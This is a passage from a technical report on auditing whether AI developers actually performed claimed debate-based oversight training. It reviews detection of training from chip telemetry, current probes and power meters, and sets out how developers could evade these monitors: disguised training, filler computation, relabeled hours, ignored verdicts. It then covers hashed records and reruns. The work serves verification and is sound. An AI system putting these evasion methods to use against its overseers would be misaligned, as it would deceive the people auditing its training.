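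Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It calculated 166 statistics from each 30-second stretch, including averages, variability and repeating patterns, and used them to decide whether the chip was training. On runs left out of its training data, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and mislabeled 3.06% of everything else as training. Accuracy stayed above 99% on undisguised work from a chip model missing from its training data.

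A false positive is a more serious error when a developer wants credit for training than when an inspector is looking for hidden training, because the inspector can follow up a false alarm. If the cluster of 10,000 H100s that ran for 60 days had only served customers, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.06% would label about 440,000 chip-hours as training, 35 times the total for the smaller debate run. The classifier outputs a probability, so an auditor deciding how much training to credit can require a higher probability than an inspector would.

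The error matters less when the auditor looks at a single job. In the worked example, policy updates took a third of the chip-hours. If the published error rates held, the classifier would label about 35% of that run as training, compared with about 3% if the developer had run the rollouts but never updated the model. It could detect a developer that ran half a million debates and trained on none of them. This assumes that the error rates carry over to reinforcement learning, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test. Their training runs were all ordinary training or fine-tuning, some of it disguised.

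The disguised runs came from a five-round contest. In each round, the researchers invented new ways to hide training, then retrained the classifier on examples of them. The first classifier missed one disguise completely, but retraining always raised detection of the known disguises to 100%.

A fairer test is to leave one of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data and see whether the classifier can still detect it. Average accuracy was 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, and 92.2% across all 20. The two designed with that access were among the hardest to detect, at 43% and 87%. For training spread over several chips, the detection rate was at least 99.6%.

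Rahman and Tajdari describe access to the classifier as a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing it. Such access would be normal, without any theft, if two governments that distrust each other agreed to use a classifier, because both would insist on inspecting it. A secret one could be rigged to produce accusations. Rival companies would probably want the same access. The normal detection rate for a new disguise would then be 43–87%. It could be lower at first, because disguises built with this access escaped detection up to 94% of the time before the last retraining. A private auditor could more easily keep its classifier secret, though a developer that failed the test would have good reason to ask how it worked. The auditor could publish the method and still keep secret which chips it would check and when.

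These results also depend on honest readings. To rule out forged counters, Rahman and Tajdari assume three protections:

- a way to read the counters that the chip's operator cannot tamper with;
- a signed connection to the auditor, so that nobody can substitute or replay old readings;
- a check that the monitoring software itself is unaltered.

Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips in one machine and had no recordings of servers handling many users at once. A large company's cluster would have many larger jobs and busier servers, so the false-positive rate there could differ a lot from 3.06%.

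They also compared the chip's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter on one desktop computer. The two readings generally rose and fell together on ordinary work. But some disguises put a heavy load on the rest of the computer, which then drew 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80. The chip's readings included none of this extra load, which is one reason to measure power from outside.

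### Measuring current outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. A developer's software cannot edit such a probe's measurements, so to alter the readings the developer would have to change the work itself or tamper with the equipment.

The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each language model during inference and three kinds of fine-tuning. Their classifier, also built from random forests, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even though its training data left out the models it was tested on. The optimizer update was the clearest sign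 of training.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four disguises. With the disguise in question left out of the training data, the classifier caught at least 99% of three of them, but only 48–88% of the fourth, depending on the language model. An extra rule that looked for the optimizer's power dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. (Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with a held-out average of 98.2% for the telemetry classifier, but that is its accuracy on the whole collection. The held-out average is 92.2%.)

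The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. That is a serious drawback for a developer with a large run to hide, but it doesn't show how much overhead it would take to make other work look like training.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. An auditor who recorded a reinforcement learning run at a random moment would rarely capture one. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, the policy update took about 10 seconds of a 413-second training step, so a five-second recording started at a random moment would overlap it only about 4% of the time.

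The auditor would therefore have to record continuously, which is feasible because the classifier doesn't need 10 million readings a second. Accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. At two bytes per reading, that would produce just under 7 gigabytes per chip per day. A thousand chips would produce about 7 terabytes a day, and each chip would need its own probe.

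### The power of a whole data center

One meter for a building or a rack would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham report that such a meter could pick up the once-a-second rhythm of large training runs, but they simulated all the power recordings. They based the training simulation on an earlier model, with parameters from published measurements. They devised the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real data.

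The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or networks become congested, so the detector tracks it across frequencies. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute stretches, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary utility data would be far too slow, with one reading every few minutes at best.

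Of the eight kinds of disguise tested, only one could hide training in most five-minute stretches. Its strongest form hid 73% of them, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of the overhead on real hardware by training a 30-million-parameter model on one chip. Disguised training needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the overhead would be as large for a frontier model.

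This detector is less suited to reinforcement learning, because the rhythm should appear only during policy updates. The larger loop of rollouts and updates is too slow for it to detect, since a 413-second loop repeats at 0.0024 Hz and the detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The training run drew 90% of the computing power in the main simulations and at least 20% in the others. If the smaller debate run used 1,000 chips in a cluster of 10,000, it would account for about 10%, which is less than in any of the simulations.

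Kimpson and colleagues warn that their method detects a periodic schedule, which is not unique to training. Servers that only process prompts can produce one under heavy load, and so can large batches of inference with no user waiting. Debate rollouts may well resemble both, so a meter could report training when the model's weights were not changing.

### What reinforcement learning does to the signatures

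All three studies sort work into training and inference (or other work), but reinforcement learning includes both. How they appear depends on how the developer arranges the chips. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, Nvidia, 2026) describes three arrangements. Rollouts and updates can take turns on the same chips. They can run on separate groups of chips, with each group waiting for the other. Or the groups can work at the same time, with updates using answers from slightly older versions of the model.

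If the stages take turns on the same chips, each chip should alternate between the two signatures, usually spending more time on rollouts. A 30-second window will sometimes contain both signatures. If the stages run on separate groups of chips, the update chips should look like ordinary training, and the rollout chips should look like servers answering customers. An auditor who saw only the rollout chips could easily mistake customers' requests for debates.

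Network traffic could help identify chips that are generating rollouts. After an update, these chips need the new weights, which take up 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. A server for customers normally needs new weights only when the developer releases a new version. If 200 gigabytes arrive every seven minutes, and the times match the steps in the experiment tracker, the chips are probably generating rollouts. This would be good evidence of reinforcement learning, but it would not show whether the rollouts were debates, because ordinary rollouts also need the new weights.

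Some systems blend the signatures of rollouts and updates to make better use of the hardware. CTRL runs both at the same time on every chip, so that updates can use arithmetic units that generation leaves idle. On H100s, tensor-core activity was 10% for rollouts alone, 56% for updates alone and 51% for both together, so a classifier might label the entire run as training. Yang and colleagues report that CTRL processed 1.11 to 2.24 times as many tokens per second as the better of two existing setups, so a developer could choose it for speed without intending to confuse an auditor.

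Power settings can also change the signature. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that adjusts the chips' clock speed separately for rollouts and updates. It cut the energy used per training token by up to 16.9% and reduced speed by less than 2%. In some arrangements, it also lowered the clock of waiting chips to 345 MHz, compared with a peak of 1,980 MHz for an H100 under default control. A reference signature recorded before a developer installed this controller might not match the same work afterwards. The auditor should record a new reference after any such change, using the developer's current software and settings.

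### Does debate have a recognizable signature?

A classifier with only the labels "training" and "inference" cannot distinguish debate from ordinary reinforcement learning, since both alternate between generation and updates. Telling them apart would require finding a difference within the rollouts. Several differences might indicate debate, but each could also have other causes.

| What debate adds | How it might show | What else could look similar |
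|---|---|---|
| Several models served at once | Groups of chips with different memory use and power | Reward models and other helper models |
| Turns that wait for each other | Waves of reading and writing within one rollout stage | A model that revises its answer or waits for a software tool |
| Growing transcripts | More reading and more cached text in later turns | Long documents or long chains of reasoning |
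| A judge | A stretch of reading followed by a short verdict | A reward model that writes an analysis |

The number of models is weak evidence of whether training used debate or ordinary reinforcement learning. Two debaters can be the same model with different instructions, in which case the chips hold only one set of debater weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning may use several models. Sharma and colleagues mention methods that also train a value model, which estimates how well an answer will score, and they expect the extra stages to place their own demands on the chips.

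In practice, a server handles many debates at once, and while one debate's critic waits for the first answer to finish, the server works on others. The pauses between turns may therefore not appear in the chip's measurements. They would be distinctive if the server handled one debate at a time, and would also be visible if the software kept all the debates on the same turn. In that second case, each turn would begin with a burst of reading, followed by generation that tails off as the speeches finish.

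The amount of reading seems the most promising way to distinguish debate from ordinary reinforcement learning with short questions and one answer to each. Suppose that in a 60,000-token debate, the models read 40,000 tokens at 40% utilization and write 20,000 at 4%, as in the earlier examples. Reading then takes about a sixth of the rollout time, compared with almost none in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, if a cache supplies 30,000 of the tokens read, reading falls to about 5% of the time. The cache would grow during the debate, but the chip's reported memory use could stay flat because serving software often reserves the cache's memory in advance.

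A judge model adds more processing of existing text, but nearly any reward model does too, as does the extra pass many systems make over finished rollouts before an update.

A classifier could probably distinguish debate from the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, with one answer per question and a fixed scoring rule, if it had recordings of both on the same system. Debate would be much harder to distinguish from training with a reward model that writes out its reasoning. It may be hardest to distinguish from consultancy, the method in Elasky and colleagues' experiment in which a model defends its answer to a judge and faces no opponent, because the classifier would have to determine from chip readings whether some of the text came from a critic.

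None of the studies cited here tested any of these comparisons. The closest work identifies different kinds of inference. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed counters inside the chip to oversee models without seeing their contents. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as separating families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy. The instructions for the published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) describe a different task, checking whether a model is at least or at most a claimed size. The tests use claimed limits 25% above and below the true size and check whether the method correctly accepts or rejects each one.

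Size checks would help an auditor test a debate claim, even though they cannot identify a debate. The auditor could use them to catch a developer that declared large debaters and used small ones. If the declared judge is smaller than the debaters, the auditor could also check that a model of the judge's size was running. But collecting the counters slows the workload. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so an hour of normal work would take between 13 and 54 hours. This would be practical for a few short samples, but not for the 8,400 H100-hours of rollouts in the worked example.

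### An experiment on debate

A proper test would train the same models on the same questions and hardware with five methods:

1. reinforcement learning with a fixed scoring rule;
2. reinforcement learning with a reward model that writes out its reasoning;
3. reinforcement learning in which the model revises its own answer over several turns;
4. consultancy;
5. debate.

The researchers should match the number of tokens each method reads and writes as closely as they can. Otherwise the classifier might learn only that debates are longer, and could then mistake a developer's longer answers for debates. They should use all three arrangements of chips that Sharma and colleagues describe, and turn caching on in some runs and off in others.

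A 30-second window is too short to show the structure of a debate, so researchers training a classifier for this would record chip telemetry, network traffic and externally measured current continuously over perhaps 30 complete loops of rollouts and updates. They would then test the classifier on models and training software missing from its training data, since an auditor will often face a system that nobody has recorded before.

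With four models and three repeats, the experiment's five methods and three arrangements would require 180 runs. If each run used eight chips and a loop took seven minutes, the total would be about 5,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 at $10 per chip-hour. That is about 43 times the compute used in Rahman and Tajdari's study, but less than half the compute used in the smaller debate run.

The most useful result would be how often the classifier confused debate with consultancy. If it could tell the two apart on unfamiliar systems, auditors could check every hour of rollouts without reading transcripts. If it did no better than guessing, they would need the transcripts to establish which method the developer used.

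A second round should include runs built to imitate debate. The three detection studies tested only attempts to hide training. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly excluded work that imitates the schedule of training, because a developer with training to hide would gain nothing by faking evidence of it.

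## How the records can be padded and what it costs

A developer that wants credit for debates it never held benefits if its chips appear to be training. The detection studies left out this motive. The developer could pad its records by running or recording work that serves no claimed purpose, so that the totals match. It could also relabel work by recording useful work of one type as another.

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the smaller debate run would cost $37,800 for its full 12,600 hours, including about $25,000 for 8,400 hours of rollouts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions would take 7,000 hours and cost $21,000. A developer that trained the ordinary way and claimed debate would therefore save $16,800, if it could explain the missing 5,600 hours.

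### Five ways to overstate oversight

The costs below come on top of the ordinary training run.

| What the developer does | Extra computing cost | Records that would look right | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes false entries | None | Its own scheduler logs, experiment trackers and telemetry files | Invoices, outside power readings, hashes of earlier records |
| Runs meaningless computation | $16,800 | Invoices, meters, chip-hour totals | The code, the lack of transcripts |
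| Does real work slowly or repeatedly | $16,800 | The same, plus the type of work | A timed run, a search for duplicates |
| Relabels other useful work | None | Invoices, meters, chip-hour totals, perhaps the type of work | Transcripts, the rest of the ledger, interviews |
| Holds real debates and ignores the verdicts | $25,200 | All of the above, plus transcripts and verdicts | Re-running policy updates and comparing the weights |

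A developer can add false entries to its log at almost no cost. But if it rented its chips, a log showing 12,600 chip-hours instead of the actual 7,000 wouldn't match the invoice. A company that owns 10,000 chips could hide a few thousand invented chip-hours in its total.

Entries can also exaggerate how much work the chips did per hour. Baker and colleagues mention that a developer could claim to have run the same job more times than it did, or declare a model's output when a calculation that needed less compute could have predicted it. If the claim is about training with debate, the developer might declare a judge with 100 billion parameters but use one with 10 billion, which would cut the judge's computing by 90%.

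A developer could pad its records by running meaningless computation, which uses real chip-hours. The invoice, the meter readings and the start and end times in the scheduler's log would all be accurate, and only the job's name would be false. But this computation would produce no debates, so the auditor can pick hours from the ledger at random and ask for the debate transcripts from those hours.

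Deliberately slow work is harder to prove. If the developer stretched its ordinary rollouts from 2,800 hours to 8,400, utilization would fall from 20% to just under 7%, which is normal for generating text. The developer could also run only a fifth of the declared debates, at a fifth of the speed, and every transcript would be real. The auditor could count the transcripts and time a few hundred debates on the same machines. But a developer willing to slow down the main run could also slow down the test, so an engineer working for the auditor should check the settings before the test.

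If the developer pads the records by repeating debates, the auditor can search for copies. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for exact and approximate duplicates and requiring them to be rare. Some duplication is innocent. Restarting after a crash repeats work, and reinforcement learning often uses several attempts at the same question, though two debates on the same question should still contain different speeches.

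Relabeling hours leaves a gap in the records of the work they were taken from. If the developer labels hours spent answering customers as debate hours, the ledger will have too few hours to account for the answers customers received. This check works only when the relabeled share is large, but 5,600 hours is just 0.04% of the earlier cluster's total.

Staff may know more than the ledger shows. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the declarations about their own work during supervised visits to an office the auditor controls. Engineers who spent March training a coding model would probably notice a declaration that their machines had been running debates. But Baker and colleagues caution that a company could hide each team's work from the others and rely on a few loyal accomplices. Relabeling workloads may require very few people.

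Interviews would be less useful against a developer that holds real debates and ignores the verdicts. The engineers who ran the debates could truthfully confirm every detail and still not know which scores trained the released model. Ignoring the verdicts is the only one of the five methods that uses more computing than honest debate training. The developer uses 7,000 hours for ordinary training and 8,400 for debate, and the total of 15,400 is 2,800 more than if it had trained on the debates. Developers normally discard some debates when they filter their training data. To check what share of the debates was used in updates, as the developer declared, the auditor must re-run parts of the training.

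### Filler computation as ordinary engineering

If an auditor finds chips multiplying matrices for no apparent reason, the purpose may be to protect the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how synchronized pauses in large training jobs cause power swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts.

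In the training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the variation in power draw was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, close to frequencies at which turbine shafts and long transmission lines naturally vibrate. Swings at those frequencies can build up and damage equipment. As a precedent, they cite a faulty generating unit in Florida that set off oscillations in the grid in January 2019. The unit's own swings were about 200 megawatts, and the oscillations stopped only when it went out of service.

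One solution is to run other work on the chips during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each chip's activity every millisecond. When activity drops, Firefly starts a series of matrix multiplications, and it backs off when the training job needs the chip again. It could raise power to 100% of the chip's rated maximum while slowing the training job by less than 5%. It also used a considerable share of the servers' CPU capacity.

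Firefly uses artificial work as the filler because such work can start and stop at once. A useful, lower-priority job would waste less energy, but the software would have to save and restore the job's state at every interruption, which would slow down both the smoothing and the main training.

Nvidia's GB200 has a similar function built in. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip draws at least that much even when its work requires less. It can also hold that level for a set time after the work stops. In a simulation based on the recorded training job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining smoothing on the chip with batteries in the racks, which waste much less energy. Their results come from tests and simulations, and they don't claim that any of the three companies runs Firefly routinely.

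*A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a filler program that Oracle adopted in its cloud and tested on real training jobs. The program repeatedly sends the chip a tiny task and times the reply. It adds filler when the reply is quick, which means the chip is idle, and stops when the reply is slow, which means it is getting in the way of the training job. It reacts within about 5 milliseconds. Oracle says the effect on training speed was minimal but gives no measurement, and its published chart shows an artificial test workload.

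Oracle also says that Nvidia's built-in smoothing lasts only one to two years, depending on use, so software filler may remain common. Choukse and colleagues are more optimistic. They call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with the chip's typical five years, but say only real use will settle the question.

This kind of filler shouldn't affect a count of chip-hours much, because it runs in hours that the training job had already booked. But it increases electricity use and the number of operations, so an auditor who estimated the training work from either would count the filler as training. The chip's readings can't easily correct the error because, as Choukse and colleagues point out, the chip has no activity or power counters for individual programs. Oracle also finds it hard to tell from standard readings whether "busy" is coming from training "or from the smoother".

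Smoothing can also interfere with workload classification. The building-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated is designed to detect a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, which is within the range that Choukse and colleagues want to suppress. Choukse and colleagues advise retuning Firefly for new workloads so that the original power patterns are "well hidden". They want to protect the grid, but the smoothing would also hide this rhythm from an auditor.

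Filler is therefore not evidence of fraud, but a developer that uses it should declare it. If the chips are rented, the auditor can compare the declaration with what the cloud provider reports, because Choukse and colleagues say software smoothing requires the developer and the provider to work closely together. The auditor can also check when the filler ran, since smoothing fills short gaps in a training job and perhaps a short period at the end. A separate job that multiplies matrices for three days has no gaps to fill, so the developer should have another explanation for it, such as a stress test of new machines.

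### Padding inside a genuine program

Filler can also be part of the training program. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could undermine compute accounting by declaring a harmless job and padding its code with many unnecessary instructions. The job would appear to need more computing than it does, and the government could use the spare time for something secret. In their main example, the government submits the padded code but never runs the unnecessary part. A developer that overstates its oversight might run the padding to fill hours, or only claim to have run it.

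Baker and colleagues propose examining the code with a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. Compilers already look for calculations whose results are never used, because removing them makes programs faster. An AI model trained on code could look for less obvious cases. Baker and colleagues still consider this the hardest form of padding to counter. Real training code also contains a lot of work that looks unnecessary to an outsider, such as forward passes repeated to save memory.

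They suggest two further checks that could help here:

- *Standard structure.* The developer divides its training code into the expected parts: a forward pass, a backward pass and a rule for updating the weights. The auditor can tightly restrict what the backward pass and the update rule may do, and concentrate on the forward pass. Since this version may run more slowly, the developer may have to submit a second one that runs at the claimed speed.
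- *Expected results.* More training computing usually improves a model by a roughly predictable amount, so a model that is much worse than its declared computing suggests may have had less real training.

The structure check would probably work better for policy updates than for debates, because the steps of an update are fairly standard, while a debate program can legitimately include extra drafts, several judges or a second round of questions. The results check needs a known relationship between compute and performance. Baker and colleagues warn that even established relationships are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain. A new oversight method would have little history from which to estimate one.

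They also suggest storing programs securely so that auditors can re-examine them when better methods exist. This could deter a developer that expects to fool today's checks but can't be sure of fooling the ones used in 2030.

### What a chip-hour costs

The assumed $3 is close to current market prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.82 per hour, based on prices from many cloud companies and a survey of contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 on 16 October 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53 in a sample of 36 listings.

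The largest cloud companies charge more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed reserved H100s at $5.19 per hour in most US regions before a price update due in October 2026. The new price is $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a vendor's guide updated that month. Across this range of prices, the 8,400 rollout hours would cost between $23,000 and $50,000.

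Imitating the rollouts used to be more expensive. In the second half of 2023, SemiAnalysis' index was $6.62 an hour, so the same hours would have cost about $56,000. The index had fallen to $2.79 by July 2025 and changed little over the following months.

A developer with idle chips would pay far less than the rental price to run filler, because it has already paid for the hardware. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5,600 hours of filler would use about 3,900 kWh, which costs roughly $400 at 10 cents per kWh. Powering the rest of the server might double that. But when chips are scarce, filler can cost more than the rental price because it displaces other work. SemiAnalysis lists H100s as sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026, so a developer that needed more at short notice might have had to wait.

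### Who gains from padding

If a developer skipped debate only to save compute, it would save 5,600 H100-hours, but filler would use the same amount. The developer would still spend $37,800, as much as the debates would have cost, and would also have to keep the substitution secret. Padding the records with slow or repeated work would cancel the savings too.

If a thousand chips are idle for a whole night, the developer could run either real debates or filler on them without displacing other work. But if the idle time comes in scattered half-hours on different machines, the developer can use it for filler but not for a synchronized training run. The auditor should therefore check whether the debate hours form blocks in which a training run could have taken place.

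A developer with other reasons for skipping the work could gain a lot from filler:

- *Expert time.* In the earlier example of expert-assisted reward modeling, dropping the specialists would save $5 million, and imitating the AI help that accompanies their work would cost only $1,680.
- *Delay.* If ten engineers who cost $500,000 a year each would need a month to get debate training working, their time costs about $420,000. This is 25 times the cost of the filler, before counting any sales lost to a later release.
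- *Model performance.* Debate might make the model worse at something customers pay for. The developer could then afford to hold all the debates, ignore the verdicts and release the model it preferred. The $25,200 for the unused rollouts would be a minor expense for most companies with a commercial model.

For the larger debate run, with 100 times as many debates, padding would cost $1.68 million in filler or $2.52 million in debates that nobody used. Those sums might deter a small company, but a large one could still pay them to avoid a worse flagship product.

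Relabeling saves the developer money whatever its motive for skipping debate, because it uses computing hours that the developer was going to spend anyway. A developer that skipped debate to save computing keeps the whole $16,800, and one that skipped it to save expert time keeps the $5 million without buying any filler. Changing the project names in a ledger takes perhaps an hour of someone's time. The larger drawback is the risk that an employee talks or that the auditor asks for transcripts. An auditor with limited time should therefore look for relabeled work before filler.

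### What a matching total is worth

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to calculate how much a match should change an auditor's mind. It uses odds, where 1 to 1 means that the developer is equally likely to have done the work or not:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the work was done) / P(match if it was not)

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often developers pad their records. Suppose an honest developer's total matches the prediction 95% of the time and otherwise misses because of crashes, missing logs or a poor estimate of utilization. If a developer that skipped the work can still produce a match 70% of the time, a match raises the odds that the work was done by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4. If padding were hard and that developer could produce a match only 5% of the time, the factor would be 19.

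| Chance of a match if the work was not done | Factor by which the odds rise | Starting from a 50% chance that the work was done | Starting from a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 58% | 25% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 76% | 44% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 83% |

With the 70% figure, an auditor who began with serious doubts would still have them after the match. Expert-assisted reward modeling can use the same computing with or without experts, so the two probabilities may be equal, in which case the factor is 1 and the match provides no evidence.

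Under the same assumptions, a mismatch is more informative than a match. An honest developer fails to match 5% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time, so a mismatch lowers the odds that the developer is honest by a factor of six. An auditor who started out 50% confident that the developer was honest would drop to about 14%. The total is therefore worth checking even though a match proves little, because some dishonest developers will not have padded their records or will have done it badly.

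The 70% could include both deliberate and lucky matches. Suppose 60% of developers that skipped the work pad or relabel their records well enough to match, and a quarter of the other 40% match by luck because the auditor accepts a wide range of totals, adding 10%. Better utilization estimates would reduce the lucky matches, but even if they eliminated them, a match would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.6. To get that factor near 19, the auditor would also have to prevent nearly all the deliberate matches.

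More records of the same kind won't do that. Suppose the invoice, the electricity meter and the scheduler log all match. Running filler for 5,600 hours would make all three match, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one of them alone. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 for each record, for a total factor of about 2.7, is valid only if the records could fail independently. Debate transcripts are a better addition, since filler doesn't produce any.

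## Re-running samples and tying them to the trained weights

Filler computation can make an invoice, a power meter reading and a scheduler log all match a false claim, so an auditor needs evidence of what the chips actually computed. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers agreements between rival governments, with rules such as keeping an AI's written reasoning readable or registering every checkpoint. Cankaya expects totals, such as training FLOP or the split between training and inference, to reveal little about compliance with such rules, and concludes that the evidence must identify each workload, down to a single pass through the model.

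Cankaya asserts this rather than demonstrating it, and invites readers to dispute it. If a rule only caps training compute, the verifier wants a total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from a record of power draw. That limit could help enforce a cap, but it could not be used to check a claim about debates. Cankaya's argument seems right for claims about method.

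### Committing before the draw

Cankaya's design has four steps:

1. *Capture.* Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
2. *Commitment.* The devices hash the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes. The developer keeps the original data and lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. *Random selection.* The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the data behind them.
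4. *Re-execution.* Trusted machines inside the developer's building check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the results.

The developer has to commit to the hashes before the auditor picks the 50 debates, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could run only those 50. Once it has committed, it can't change the records, and it doesn't know which ones the auditor will check.

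The developer fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the developer may have lied about the work, recorded a setting wrongly or had a technical fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing on an investigation procedure before using it.

Since rival governments don't trust each other's chips, Cankaya's design uses at least three independently built computers, which release a result only if their results match. The heavy calculation can run on ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. A small trusted computer gives these chips the inputs but withholds the claimed answer, so they cannot copy it.

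Much of this equipment is meant to protect secrets from a hostile state. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could probably use a few of the developer's own servers, disconnected from the network, while still withholding the claimed answers from those servers. Baker and colleagues worry that storing customers' data for re-running could breach confidentiality, but debate transcripts needn't contain customer data.

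### What network capture would add

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a capture device in more detail. It sits between the data center and the outside world, hashes everything that passes, and overwrites parts of the message headers that someone could use to smuggle out information. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They focus on traffic from customers and leave replaying the computation to other work.

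*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes similar capture and adds a test. The auditor picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room to smuggle out the results of secret work. The paper only outlines a plan for a prototype.

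Both designs are meant to stop undeclared results from leaving the data center. A debate run inside one data center might send almost nothing through the outer cables except the questions at the start and the finished model at the end. If the developer uses separate groups of chips to generate rollouts and perform updates, capturing traffic between them would be more useful, because the hashes would record which checkpoint was in use during each debate.

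A developer that overstates its debate training has little reason to avoid the capture device, though. The auditor could therefore start with hashes from the training software and add network capture only if the budget allows.

### Drawing and re-running debates

The record of each debate has to include the question, the instructions to the debaters and judge, the hashes of their checkpoints, the software settings, every speech and the verdict. It must also include the seed, a number that determines a model's random choices among plausible next tokens. The auditor loads the stated checkpoint, checks whether it would have produced the speeches, reruns the judge on the recorded transcript and compares the verdicts.

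If a share p of the declared debates is false and the auditor draws n at random, the chance of drawing at least one false debate is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of debates that are false | Draws needed for a 99% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

These numbers barely depend on whether the developer declared 500,000 debates or 50 million. A developer that wants to save much money has to fake a large share of its debates, which makes it easier to catch. If it held only a fifth of the debates it declared, three draws would probably be enough. The formula assumes that the check recognizes every false debate it examines. If the check recognized only 80% of them, the auditor would need 56 draws instead of 44.

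Re-running even the largest sample in the table would cost about $12, at $3 per H100-hour. Its 459 debates contain about 27.5 million tokens, which take 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process with the models in the earlier example. Because the auditor's machines can process the finished speeches instead of generating them again, they might reach 40% utilization and finish in about four H100-hours.

Storing the checkpoints is a bigger problem. Suppose the run made 1,000 updates, each using 500 debates. A random sample of 459 debates would come from about 370 different checkpoints, which take up 74 terabytes at 200 gigabytes each. The auditor could draw debates soon after each update, so that the developer can delete any checkpoint with no sampled debates. Drawing several debates from the same checkpoint would also save space, but if the developer faked entire batches, checking ten debates from one batch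 would be little more likely to catch it than checking one.

Random draws can also miss duplicates. A developer could hold 100,000 debates, list each one five times, and pass every rerun. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced a related problem in *INTELLECT-2*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model using rollouts from strangers' computers. To stop contributors from choosing easy questions or ones they had already answered, the software picked the questions using a formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, which anyone could recalculate to check the choice. A similar rule could assign a question and a seed to every debate, which would make copies easy to spot.

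The auditor can rerun an AI judge but not a human one, and should compare the AI judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts. If the judge originally gave one side a 51% chance of being right and the rerun gives 49%, the verdict flips even though the difference is trivial.

### Why reruns differ

Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01. AI chips split large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together.

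These differences are tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the speech may then differ. A checker therefore feeds the recorded text into the model and tests each token given the text before it, instead of letting the model write a new speech.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a practical check. Before choosing a token, a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the last hidden state. While the model writes, TOPLOC saves the 128 largest of these numbers every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The checker later processes the whole text at once and compares its own numbers with the saved ones. It counts how many differ in rough size, then compares the finer digits of the rest.

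Ong and colleagues measured how much honest reruns differed across chips and software, then set the tolerance above the largest difference.

| Difference between the original and the rerun | Values, out of 128, that differ in rough size |
|---|---|
| Only the chips or the software | 28 at most |
| Limit for passing | 38 |
| An added instruction | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

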